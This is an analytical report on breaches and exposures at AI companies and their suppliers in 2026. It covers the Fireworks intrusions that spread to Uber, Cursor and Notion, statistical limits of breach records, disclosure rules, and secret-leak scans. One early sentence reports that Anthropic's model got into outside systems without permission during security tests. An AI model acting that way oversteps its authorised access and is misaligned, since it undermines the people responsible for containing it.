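# What the breach record shows about security at fast-growing AI companies

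## The companies, the incidents and the question

Artificial intelligence companies have grown in revenue and market value faster than almost any firms before them. Many have also had security incidents since 2023. Intruders have copied customer data, software faults have shown users one another's information, and staff or suppliers have left databases and passwords publicly accessible. The question is whether these incidents together show that AI companies have weaker security than their size, value and data warrant. The answer matters most for the few companies that train the most capable models, because customers and governments rely heavily on what those companies say about their own security.

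In this report, a breach means that an outsider or an unauthorised insider got into systems or data. An exposure means that a company left systems or data open to people who should not have access, whether or not anyone is known to have reached them. "Incident" covers both. The breach record is the set of incidents that have become public, an unknown fraction of those that happened.

One group of cases doesn't fit these terms well, because the AI company's own model was the intruder. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed before its stock market listing that its model had got into outside systems without permission during security tests. Such cases are more relevant to how a lab contains its models than to how well it keeps attackers out.

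### Owning a control and having one that works

Security maturity means how reliably a company's protective practices work day to day, rather than which tools or policies it has. Alerts, the automatic warnings a system sends when something looks wrong, show the difference clearly.

In 2026 an intruder used valid credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system) belonging to one of Uber's suppliers to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for that supplier. Uber had alerts but says they never fired, according to the security engineer David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*. At Northflank, a company that hosts other firms' applications, an alert did fire during a break-in that the company disclosed in late October 2026. It arrived at 11:43, engineers looked at it a minute later, and they had a first network patch in place at 12:02, according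 to Northflank's own timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026).

The two companies would score the same on a checklist, but only one of them noticed its breach. Even so, Northflank told its customers to assume that the intruders had decrypted all environment variables, the settings where applications commonly keep keys and passwords. The timeline begins with the alert, so it doesn't show how long the intruders had already been inside. A mature company can still be breached, so a single breach is weak evidence of poor security. How the company noticed, how fast it acted and how much the intruder could reach by then are better evidence, when the company publishes those details.

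A customer who asks an AI company about its security usually gets documents, such as a policy, a list of tools or perhaps a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant judges whether the company's controls meet set criteria. Incidents are worth studying because they are among the few occasions when people outside the company learn how well the controls worked under pressure.

### Three kinds of company and what a thief would want from them

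Frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, train the most capable general models. Their most distinctive asset is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it and without being monitored by its maker. Anthropic told prospective investors that weights are high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, as Zhou notes in *The China Clause* (2026). The labs also hold an enormous number of chats. OpenAI reported more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026 (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026), and people at work type into a chatbot much of what they would put in an internal email.

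Inference providers run AI models for other firms, on their own or rented computers. A wider group of infrastructure companies hosts applications, handles logins or runs background jobs. Few members of the public have heard of any of these companies, but they hold other companies' credentials in bulk. Fireworks AI, the supplier in Uber's case, is an inference provider. Criminals broke into it in October 2026 and took billing information, datasets and secrets (stored credentials that software uses), as Greig reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). They also reached some customers' unfinished model weights, according to the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. So the weights of models well below the frontier are also at risk, though a half-trained model for one customer's task is worth much less to a thief than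 a lab's flagship.

Thieves can also steal computing time from these companies. In an attack called LLMjacking, a thief takes a key to an AI service and resells the access through an underground gateway, and the key's owner gets the bill. Google and its security arm Mandiant warned on 2 November 2026 that such attacks were growing fast, and that some victims had run up more than $100,000 in abnormal charges in a single day, 杨 reports. Northflank's customers complained of the same kind of abuse. One advantage over stealing documents is that the criminal doesn't have to find a buyer for a particular company's files.

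Application startups build products on AI models, usually models that others made. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is typical. Notion is an older company that makes a document workspace, but its AI features put it in much the same position. These firms hold customers' files, which their products need to read to be useful, and chats about those files. Notion told customers that intruders had reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be tied to a particular user, as Arghire reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Coding tools carry a further risk because an AI agent working on software leaves a trace, or record of its steps, that can include the passwords it used. Cursor found unredacted credentials in traces that an intruder had opened, according to David.

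Uber, Cursor and Notion all trace their incidents to Fireworks. A startup is only as secure as the suppliers that hold its keys and data, so blame is hard to assign. Incidents are also hard to count, because one break-in at a supplier can appear in a list four times under four names.

### How fast they have grown

Anthropic offers the best figures because it had to publish them when it filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Nolan reports that revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025, and that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September. According to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), the number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 at the end of September 2025 to 11,900. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) cites a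 Bloomberg figure showing that Anthropic took in about $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, or roughly $3.2 million per employee, based on the September headcount.

Anthropic's valuation has grown faster than any security department could. It rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 November the company priced its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is an eightfold rise in under a year, and about $280 million of market value for each person on the September payroll.

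OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the three months to September 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In February investors valued the company at $730 billion before their investment. By November it was reportedly raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, so it has no prospectus that would give its headcount alongside these figures.

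Fireworks is an example of growth at a smaller company. Greig reports that it started in 2022 and had more than 10,000 customers four years later. As a private startup, it too can withhold its headcount and much else. This is a recurring difficulty, since the smaller the company, the less outsiders know about how many people look after its systems.

These figures don't all bear equally on security. A $1.5 trillion valuation is mostly a bet on future profits, which a thief can't steal. Customer numbers are more relevant, because each large customer brings data, connections to its own systems and keys that someone has to issue, track and eventually cancel. A company that has twelve times as many large customers as a year ago probably has many times as many keys. Headcount roughly limits how many people could be doing that work, but most of the 5,300 people at Anthropic do something else, and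 the share who work on security is a separate question.

The largest labs can afford good security. According to Tully, Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. If its protection falls short, the more likely causes are a lack of time, attention and experienced people.

Growth has also slowed a little. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz calls "not good growth" by the company's own standard. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, held at about $50 billion through October and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If haste causes the incidents, slower growth should reduce them, but only after a lag, because old keys and forgotten databases stay in place until someone looks for them.

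### The record in outline

The incidents of 2023 include a software fault that showed chatbot users parts of one another's accounts, and an intrusion into a frontier lab's internal discussion forum. In 2024 an intruder accessed secrets on a platform where developers share and host models. In 2025 a lab left a database open to the internet, and an analytics supplier lost data about a lab's customers. During 2026 the incidents became more frequent and more of them came through third parties. They included a poisoned open-source component, a compromised outside tool on an employee's account, and access rules that let one customer read another's projects. That autumn, the infrastructure firms WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev disclosed hacks within a few days of one another, as Arghire reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026). Another infrastructure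 firm, Fireworks, told customers on 9 November about its second hack in weeks, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The incidents range from harmless to serious, and for some exposures there is no sign that anyone looked at the data except the researcher who found it.

### Two readings

One reading of this list is that AI companies repeat basic errors because they grow too fast. The best evidence for this is that open databases, missing permission checks and keys that grant more access than necessary were familiar problems, with standard remedies, long before chatbots. An attacker needs no great skill to exploit them. On this view, the errors persist because a fast-growing company ships a product, signs customers by the thousand, and puts off the dull work of reviewing who has access to what.

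The rival explanation, the heavy-attack reading, is that AI firms are ordinary young companies facing unusually heavy attack and scrutiny. They make the same mistakes as other young software companies, but more people are trying to break in. Arghire describes hackers who harvest AI access tokens and use AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks. Fireworks says the group that attacked it was well known and motivated by money. The labs also face foreign intelligence services that want their model weights. Researchers and reporters are watching too, and an open database that would go unnoticed at a payroll software company becomes international news when it belongs to an AI lab.

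Both readings have advocates with something to gain. A company that has lost its customers' data would much rather blame a sophisticated attacker than a missing permission check, and a consultant who sells security reviews benefits from saying that the basics were missing. The readings can also both be true, since a careless company with valuable keys will be breached more often than a careless company without them.

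The two explanations, fast growth and heavy attack and scrutiny, predict different things. If fast growth is to blame, we would expect AI companies to have more incidents per firm-year (one company observed for one year) than other young software companies that attract similar attention from attackers and the press. We would also expect most of the causes to be basic security failures, and AI companies to have fewer security staff than slower-growing firms of the same size. If heavy attack and scrutiny are to blame, most of the gap in incident rates should disappear when AI companies are compared with companies of the same age that hold something equally easy to sell. A single incident can't show which explanation is right, because nearly every incident has both a mundane cause and a motivated attacker or an eager reporter.

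Being attacked more often would only partly excuse AI companies' breaches. The question is whether a company's protection matches what it holds, and a company that draws more attackers needs more protection than its peers. A bank with the locks of an average shop is badly protected. Even if AI firms are no more careless than other companies of their age, their security could fall well short of what their customers' data and their own model weights require.

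## What a list of breaches can and cannot show

A breach reaches a public list only after four things have happened. Someone attacked the company, the attack worked, somebody noticed, and somebody told the public. The number of incidents to expect on record for a company in a given year is therefore:

expected recorded incidents = attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × chance that someone detects the success × chance that someone discloses it

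The first factor depends mainly on what the company holds and how famous it is. The second is what most people mean by a company's security. The third depends partly on security, because good monitoring raises it, but outsiders often detect the breach. The fourth depends mainly on law, contracts and the company's own choice.

Exposures fit the same model with a small change. A database can be exposed without an attacker, so the first two factors become the number of systems a company runs and the chance that it leaves one open. The third factor depends heavily on how many researchers are looking for exposed systems.

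Suppose Firm A is well known and well protected, while Firm B is obscure and sloppy about security. All the numbers in this example are made up.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.2% | 1% |
| Breaches per year | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of detection | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of disclosure | 80% | 25% |
| Recorded breaches per year | 1.44 | 0.1 |

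An attack on B is five times as likely to succeed as one on A, but A's public record grows 14 times as fast. After five years, A has about seven breaches on record. B has a 61% chance of having none, in which case its salespeople can truthfully say that it has never reported a breach.

A's customers still suffer twice as many breaches as B's, and if A holds data that draws 1,000 attacks a year, a 0.2% success rate may be too high. The record is much less misleading about how often A's customers are harmed than about how good A's protection is. B is also more vulnerable than its record suggests, because if it became as famous as A without changing its security, it would suffer ten breaches a year. A startup whose product suddenly becomes popular is in roughly that position, since attackers can find it in a week and hiring a security team takes longer.

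### Who gets attacked

Nobody outside a company can count the attacks on it, because most fail and leave no public trace. The nearest substitute is research on which companies suffer successful attacks. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021, Journal of Financial Economics) is the main study. Slides that Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020) presented on the same work describe the design. The researchers started with a public list of US breaches kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit. They kept only cases from 2005 to 2017 in which an outsider hacked in or planted malware and personal information was lost, then matched these to companies with traded shares. That left 307 attacks on 224 firms. They then estimated what distinguished firms that suffered an attack in a given year from those that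 didn't, allowing for differences between industries and between years. The samples contained between 40,000 and 54,000 firm-years, so a recorded attack of this kind happened on the order of once in 200 firm-years.

The victims were larger and more visible than other firms. Membership of the Fortune 500, a list of the biggest US companies, raised the likelihood of an attack even after allowing for size. So did a high valuation, measured by Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by what its assets would cost to replace. Firms with more intangible assets, such as software and patents, also suffered more attacks. A frontier lab fits this profile unusually well. It is famous, investors value it at far more than its assets could be sold for, and most of its worth is in software and know-how. On these estimates, it should expect more breaches than a typical listed company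 even if its protection were just as good.

Firms whose boards had a risk committee were less likely to suffer an attack. The coefficient was −0.41, larger in magnitude than the +0.25 for Fortune 500 membership in the same regression. Board attention may prevent breaches, but boards that set up a risk committee probably differ in other ways too, and those differences could explain the result.

In the study, firms with faster sales growth were, if anything, slightly less likely to suffer a recorded attack. The estimate was negative in all four versions of the regression, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that growth by itself leads to breaches. But listed companies seldom grow nearly as fast as AI companies have, so it may not carry over to a firm whose revenue rises more than tenfold in a year.

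The study can't cleanly separate the first factor from the second, because a successful attack needs both an attacker and a weakness. Firms short of money were less likely to be victims, even though they presumably spend less on protection, which hints that weak defences are not the main cause. The later factors complicate this, because a rich company may notice and report more of its breaches. Insurance Journal (2018), commenting on an earlier draft with a sample of almost 150 firms, pointed out that such a low number could mean either that successful attacks were rare or that the list had missed many.

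### Who notices

A company may discover a breach itself or hear of it from the police, a researcher, a customer or the thief, who might want a ransom. The likelihood of discovery depends on the crime. A victim of LLMjacking eventually sees the charges on its bill, whereas copying model weights adds no such charges. Uber's alerts never fired, and an intruder who drew less attention there might never have appeared in the record.

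The security researcher HD Moore tried to catch leaks that the companies themselves had missed. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that between July and November 2026 Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a fake secret, such as a key to an empty Amazon cloud account, a password or a unique web address. The team sent each secret only once, to one provider, and Moore controlled whatever it appeared to open. If anyone tried to use a secret, he could therefore tell which provider had leaked it.

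According to Faisal, intruders had got into three providers without the providers knowing. If so, all three could have shown a customer a clean record in good faith. The finding is tentative, though. Three cases don't establish how common such breaches are, and if a secret planted in a prompt later turns up, that shows only that someone along the way read the prompt. Investigators would need further evidence to tell whether that person was an intruder or a snooping employee.

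Better detection can make a company look less secure. A company that installs good monitoring in January will probably have more breaches on record by December, because it now finds intrusions it used to miss. One that deletes its logs after a week will look fine even if it was breached, because the evidence is gone.

### What a company has to disclose

Every US state has a law that requires companies to tell residents when someone acquires certain personal information about them. The laws differ, but the core definition of that information is narrow, usually a name together with a social security number, driver's licence number or financial account details. Many states have added health data, biometric data or online logins. Most exempt encrypted data if the key wasn't also taken. Many states also require companies to notify the attorney general, and some of those offices publish the notices,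 which is one way breaches get onto public lists. These laws are meant to cover data like the driver's licence data that an intruder read at Uber. They probably don't cover the chat transcripts taken from Notion, unless users had typed such details into them.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is broader, covering any information about an identifiable person, which includes a great many chats. A company must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. A supplier that handles data for another firm must tell that firm without undue delay. Authorities generally don't publish these notices, so the public may not hear of a breach even if the company complies in full. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed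 extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, so regulators would learn of fewer incidents too.

In the United States, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also requires publicly traded companies to file a public report within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The deadline runs from that decision rather than from the discovery of the incident, but the company may not unreasonably delay deciding. Whether an incident is material depends partly on the company's size, since a $20 million loss could bankrupt a startup but might go unnoticed by investors in a company worth $1.5 trillion.

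Meta and Google's parent company have been subject to this rule from the start, and Anthropic came under it when it went public in November 2026. The rule doesn't cover OpenAI or Fireworks, which are still private. Any change in Anthropic's public record from now on may therefore reflect its new legal duties, and a simple comparison of its record with OpenAI's will be unfair to one of them.

A private company may still lawfully keep many incidents to itself. If a thief copies source code, research plans or model weights but no personal data, the state breach laws don't apply. They also may not apply when an outsider reads an internal discussion forum, or when a company finds that it left a database open but sees no sign that anyone looked. Newer AI laws require only the largest developers to report some serious incidents. Contracts fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to notify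 customers. Northflank and Fireworks both wrote to their customers, and a letter to 10,000 customers doesn't stay private for long. A firm with a handful of customers, all bound to confidentiality, could send the same letter and leave no public trace.

Companies have strong reasons to use this freedom. Kamiya and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 0.8% on average over the three days around the news of an attack, and by about 1.1% when the attackers had taken financial information. Prices showed no clear fall when they had not. Most of the damage came from people finding out about the attacks. In a subsample of 75 attacks, the firms lost $104 billion in market value, against $0.57 billion in known out-of-pocket costs. The subsample contains only cases in which the price fell, which exaggerates the gap, but some gap would surely remain without that selection.

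*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the first group and about 3.6% in the second. Part of the larger fall could be a penalty for concealment, but one would also expect this pattern if managers disclosed small attacks and withheld serious ones. In that case, the public record is missing some of the worst attacks.

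A clear legal duty to report attacks seems to help. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on their knowledge of an attack before it became public when state law plainly required a report. When managers had more discretion over reporting, they tended to trade on what they had withheld. All this evidence comes from listed companies, whose share prices let researchers measure the effect. Researchers cannot do the same for a private startup that is raising money.

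### Why a run of breaches need not mean a rising rate

The cluster of AI hacks in autumn 2026 may not be a trend. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined a similar question a decade earlier, when breaches at the health insurer Anthem and the US government's personnel office had convinced many people that the problem was getting out of hand.

They used the same Clearinghouse list as Kamiya and colleagues, but included accidental losses, and analysed the 2,253 breaches up to September 2015 for which it gave the number of records. They fitted models in which the size and frequency of breaches could rise, fall or curve over time, and chose among them with a criterion that penalises needless complexity. The best model in every case was a flat line, meaning that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches, malicious or negligent, had changed in ten years. The same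 held for breaches of half a million records or more.

So many people have seen a surge partly because breach sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few breaches are far larger than the rest. The median malicious breach involved 3,141 records, while the Anthem breach involved 80 million. A yearly total or average therefore depends mostly on whether a very large breach happened that year, and sometimes on whether its size was reported correctly. The data broker Court Ventures first appeared to have lost 200 million records, but later reports cut that figure to 3.1 million. That correction alone lowered a much-quoted estimate of the growth in exposed records between 2012 and 2013 from 493% to 282%.

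The counts also vary widely from year to year. The security company Symantec reported a 62% rise in the number of breaches over the same year. Edwards and colleagues ran their constant-rate model 10,000 times, and 14% of the year-to-year changes were increases at least that large. Breaches also clustered more than they would if they occurred independently at a single steady rate. This may be because different kinds of breach have different rates, or because companies choose the same convenient days to announce bad news.

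A cluster of breaches like that of autumn 2026 is weak evidence that security is getting worse, partly because several of its entries trace back to Fireworks alone. The number of AI companies has also grown. If 200 firms each have a 2% chance of a recorded breach in a year, about four breaches will be recorded on average. With 1,000 such firms, the average is 20, even though no firm has become less safe. Showing that AI security is getting worse requires the number of breaches per firm per year, and a list of incidents doesn't include the number of firms.

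This is only partly reassuring. The data stop in 2015, before criminal gangs routinely published stolen files to force payment, and a flat trend across all US organisations over a decade doesn't imply a flat trend for AI firms in 2026. Even within the period they studied, Edwards and colleagues found one coincidence that fit their model poorly, since breaches as large as those at Anthem and the dating site Ashley Madison fell in the same year in only about 1% of simulations.

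Their list also included only breaches that had become public. They cite surveys of security professionals suggesting that between 60% and 89% of incidents go unreported, but warn that the surveys were informal and impossible to check. A constant unreported share would not distort a trend, but if a new law or closer press coverage reduces that share, the recorded count rises even when the actual number of breaches does not.

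### What a clean record is worth

Many AI companies have no recorded breach. There is a simple way to work out how much comfort to take from that.

Let λ be the true number of breaches per firm-year, n the number of firm-years observed, and d the chance that a breach is both detected and disclosed (the last two factors of the model multiplied together). The expected number of recorded breaches is then λ × n × d. If breaches arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none at all is e^(−λnd). Now look for the rate at which a clean record would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

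e^(−λnd) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / (n × d) ≈ 3 / (n × d)

That is the 95% upper limit. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call the d = 1 case the rule of three.

Suppose 20 startups are each observed for three years, or 60 firm-years in total, with no recorded breach. If every breach came to light, the limit would be 3/60, or 5% a year. But if the firms notice half their breaches and 40% of those become public, the highest figure consistent with the surveys, then d is 0.2 and the limit is 3/12, or 25% a year. The same clean record is therefore compatible with one firm in four suffering a breach each year.

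For a single company the result is close to useless. Four clean years at d = 0.2 give a limit of 3.75 breaches a year, so customers learn almost nothing from a startup's claim of a clean record, even if the claim is true. Even a large group would need a long time. Listed companies suffered a recorded attack about once in 200 firm-years, and showing that AI startups do better would take around 600 clean firm-years, or 200 startups for three years.

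The value of d is a guess, and it is lowest where security is worst. A company with no monitoring has a d close to zero, which pushes the limit towards infinity. A clean record therefore means most at a company that can show it would have noticed a breach and would have had to report it.

One recorded breach changes the estimate less than someone reading the headlines might think. Going from no breaches to one raises the upper limit on the rate by a little over half, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. The breach also proves that the rate isn't zero, but a zero rate was never plausible.

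### Scanning every firm the same way

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by looking for weaknesses themselves, with the same tools at every company, instead of relying on what companies disclose. The results then don't depend on how many criminals are interested in a company, how well it detects breaches or how honestly it reports them.

The best-known attempt for AI is the *Exposure Report* published by Wiz, a cloud security company, in November 2025. Wiz took the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic, and searched for their secrets on GitHub, where most developers store and share code. Ordinary scanners check the current public code in a company's own account. Wiz also searched old versions, deleted copies, logs and snippets, as well as the personal accounts of employees and contributors, whom it traced through followers, usernames and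 code contributions. It looked for types of key, mostly for AI services, that common scanners don't recognise.

Wiz's report found verified leaked secrets at 65% of the Forbes AI 50 companies with a GitHub presence. The report's opening mentions 50 companies, but the percentage leaves out what Wiz calls the few that weren't on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* also gives the figure as a share of firms with a GitHub footprint. Wiz doesn't say how many companies it left out. If it left out two to four, 65% comes to 30 or 31 companies.

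Some of the leaks were serious. At one company that Wiz doesn't name, a token in a deleted copy of some code gave access to about 1,000 private models, and other keys exposed the training data for many models. These count as exposures rather than breaches because Wiz doesn't claim anyone else found the keys.

Two cases suggest that the scan does more than pick out companies that publish a lot of code. One company leaked a secret although it had no public repositories (project folders) and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation. Another had 60 public repositories and 28 members, and Wiz found no leaked secrets. Wiz thinks the second company probably manages its secrets well, and concludes that leaks are preventable at that scale. That seems plausible, but these two cases are the extremes of the sample, and luck could be enough to explain them. A breakdown of leaks by the size of each company's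 GitHub footprint would have been better evidence.

How companies responded when Wiz reported the leaks may be the best indicator of their security maturity. Almost half of the reports either failed to reach the company or got no answer, and many firms had no official channel for receiving them. A developer at a careful company can still paste a key into the wrong file, but having nobody to read the email reporting it is harder to excuse and easier to fix. LangChain, which makes tools for developers, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, both fixed their leaks promptly.

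The study's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison group. Wiz didn't run the same search on 50 young software companies outside AI, so the 65% can't show that AI companies are worse than anyone else. Leaked secrets are extremely common in general. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports 29 million leaked secrets in 2025, up 34% in a year, and links AI-assisted code to a doubled rate of leaks. AI companies presumably use such tools heavily, but most software firms now do too. If the rate in a matched group of non-AI companies were 60%, Wiz's result would reflect a problem common to software companies, whereas a rate of 25% would be real evidence that AI companies are worse.

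Wiz also has an interest in the answer, because it sells security products and its report closes with advice to scan for secrets. Google, which competes with several companies on the list, had agreed to buy Wiz earlier in 2025. The leaks are still real, and outsiders can check some of the report's claims because it names firms that fixed their leaks. But a vendor has little reason to run the comparison that might make its headline less striking.

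On 10 November, Black Kite (2026), which sells risk ratings of suppliers, released the closest thing to a repeat of Wiz's study in 2026. It scanned 18,160 AI suppliers from the outside and flagged a critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2% of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026). The sample is hundreds of times larger than Wiz's, but each finding is less certain. Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*, quotes Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, calling a flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". An outside scan may misjudge which version of a program is running, or flag a machine that holds nothing of value. Some insurers nevertheless use Black Kite's data to decide whom to cover.

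Dikbiyik also told Hinton that the AI supply chain is failing in ordinary ways rather than exotic ones. That is equally consistent with AI companies neglecting basic security more than other software companies do and with their being no different. Running the same scanner on non-AI suppliers of similar age and size, and comparing the number of flags, would help distinguish the two explanations.

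## How the breaches at AI startups and their suppliers happened

The two break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks, the inference provider, are more useful to study than most breaches. Most companies publish only a few careful paragraphs after a breach, but Uber, Cursor and Notion each described the consequences of these break-ins, and Uber also had to file notices with state attorneys general. Comparing the dates reveals things that no single company spelled out.

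Fireworks has a small staff relative to its funding and valuation. Bordeaux (2026) lists 304 employees and $1.8 billion in funding, and investors valued the company at $17.5 billion in July, according to Claims Journal.

### The first intrusion, and Uber's driving licences

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David reports that the intruder had used them to read environment variables in evaluation jobs for a limited number of customers. An evaluation job runs a model through a set of tasks and scores the answers. The job may need to call other services, and customers had stored the keys and tokens for those services as secrets.

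The control that failed here was least privilege, the rule that a credential should give access only to what its holder needs. Internal credentials gave access to several customers' secrets, so one theft led to many others. Fireworks' later repairs also suggest this failure. According to 杨, they included withdrawing excess privileges and stopping the intruder from creating new credentials. Monitoring eventually detected the misuse, but Fireworks hasn't said how long it had gone on before 6 October.

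According to Uber's notice to the Iowa attorney general, which David cites, the intruder used the compromised credentials on 7 October to access the data in the cloud storage that Uber had built for Fireworks. Fireworks had discovered the misuse the day before. It told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection.

That one-day gap is the most important detail in the Uber case. Fireworks may not yet have disabled the credentials, or the intruder may have been using a copied key that only Uber could cancel. If it was a copied key, Uber couldn't act until someone warned it, which took three days. The intruder could have kept using that key against Uber even after Fireworks had stopped the misuse on its own systems. Fireworks needed a fast way to tell customers which keys to cancel, ideally within hours and before anyone knew the full extent of the damage.

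CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) explains that Uber's alerts didn't fire because the credentials were valid. Uber would have needed an alert for unusual use of valid credentials, such as connecting from a new network or copying far more files than usual.

One control at Uber did work, since the company says the credentials gave access to none of its other systems. But the intruder took names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers from images of driving licences in the storage. Stan (2026) notes in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* that it is unclear why an inference provider had such data. Uber referred questions to Fireworks, which didn't answer the specific ones.

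Early filings in three states listed 7,870 people, but the total was 149,346, about 19 times as many. By 13 October, Uber's investigation had found that the intruder had used the credentials to access Uber data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). Uber filed its notices with the states four weeks later.

### The second intrusion

While Fireworks was still investigating, it was breached again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload, which led to further loss of customer data, Greig reports. The breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a story carried by Claims Journal.

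Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day, but it had not adequately separated its development machines from customer data. Companies tend to guard development machines less strictly than the systems that serve customers, because researchers need freedom to experiment. That is reasonable if the machines neither hold sensitive data nor provide a route to it. 杨 reports that Fireworks has since tightened controls on the connections between its networks, moved some training jobs to an isolated environment and suspended customers' self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets.

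Fireworks was in the same position towards its cloud provider as Uber was towards Fireworks.

### How one key at Cursor led to the next

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a cloud storage bucket that held traces of coding agents at work. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks exposed the key and an intruder used it to copy the traces. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train models on their sessions.

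A few of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. With these, the intruder got into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and from there reached archived source code, customer support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team. One credential in this data gave access to the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons for the program. On 29 October the intruder put a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into the cache.

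Cursor's shared key was read-only, which was sensible but gave little protection because the data it could read included other keys. Cursor could have stopped the attack by restricting the Fireworks key to Fireworks' own network, scanning the traces for passwords before sharing them, or deleting old traces. It extended network restrictions and secret scanning afterwards.

The last step was also preventable. Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from a public source called Open VSX, which never contained the malware, so automatically comparing the cached copy with the original would presumably have caught the difference. The tampered version was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*, and at most 5,000 users downloaded it.

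The extension tried to install a back door for remote login. On most machines, the crucial step needed administrator rights that the extension didn't have, and mistakes in the malicious code made failure even more likely. Cursor's users were partly lucky, but a security control also protected them. Cursor releases its main program from a separate code hosting system, which the intruder never reached. A tampered version of Cursor itself would have done much more harm. Microsoft had independently analysed the malicious extension in October, according to Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026), so the description of the malware doesn't rely on Cursor's account alone.

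Cursor says its monitoring identified the unauthorised activity, but does not say when. The alert may have come before the marketplace attack and failed to prevent it, or the attack may have triggered the alert.

### What Notion heard, and when

Notion (2026) published the most precise timeline of the three. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks said customer data might be involved. It confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion wrote to affected customers on 9 November.

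Notion's reactions took from a few hours to a day or two. Most of the delay was at Fireworks, which gave its first warning nine days after the second intrusion and didn't mention customers until four days after that. If the transcripts were taken in the first intrusion, the delay was a month.

The stolen data were AI chat transcripts that Notion had used for a feature summarising how customers use AI. For the vast majority of workspaces, Notion had sent the transcripts without labels showing who wrote them, which reduced the harm. But the transcripts still contained whatever people had typed, so Notion advised customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted in. Cursor's traces had the same problem, because both people and coding agents put passwords into text that then goes wherever the company sends its AI data.

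### "No evidence" in October

In its first notice, on 9 October, Fireworks disclosed the access to customers' secrets and said there was no evidence of access to customer models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers passing through its service). On 9 November, it expanded the list of accessed data to include account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models.

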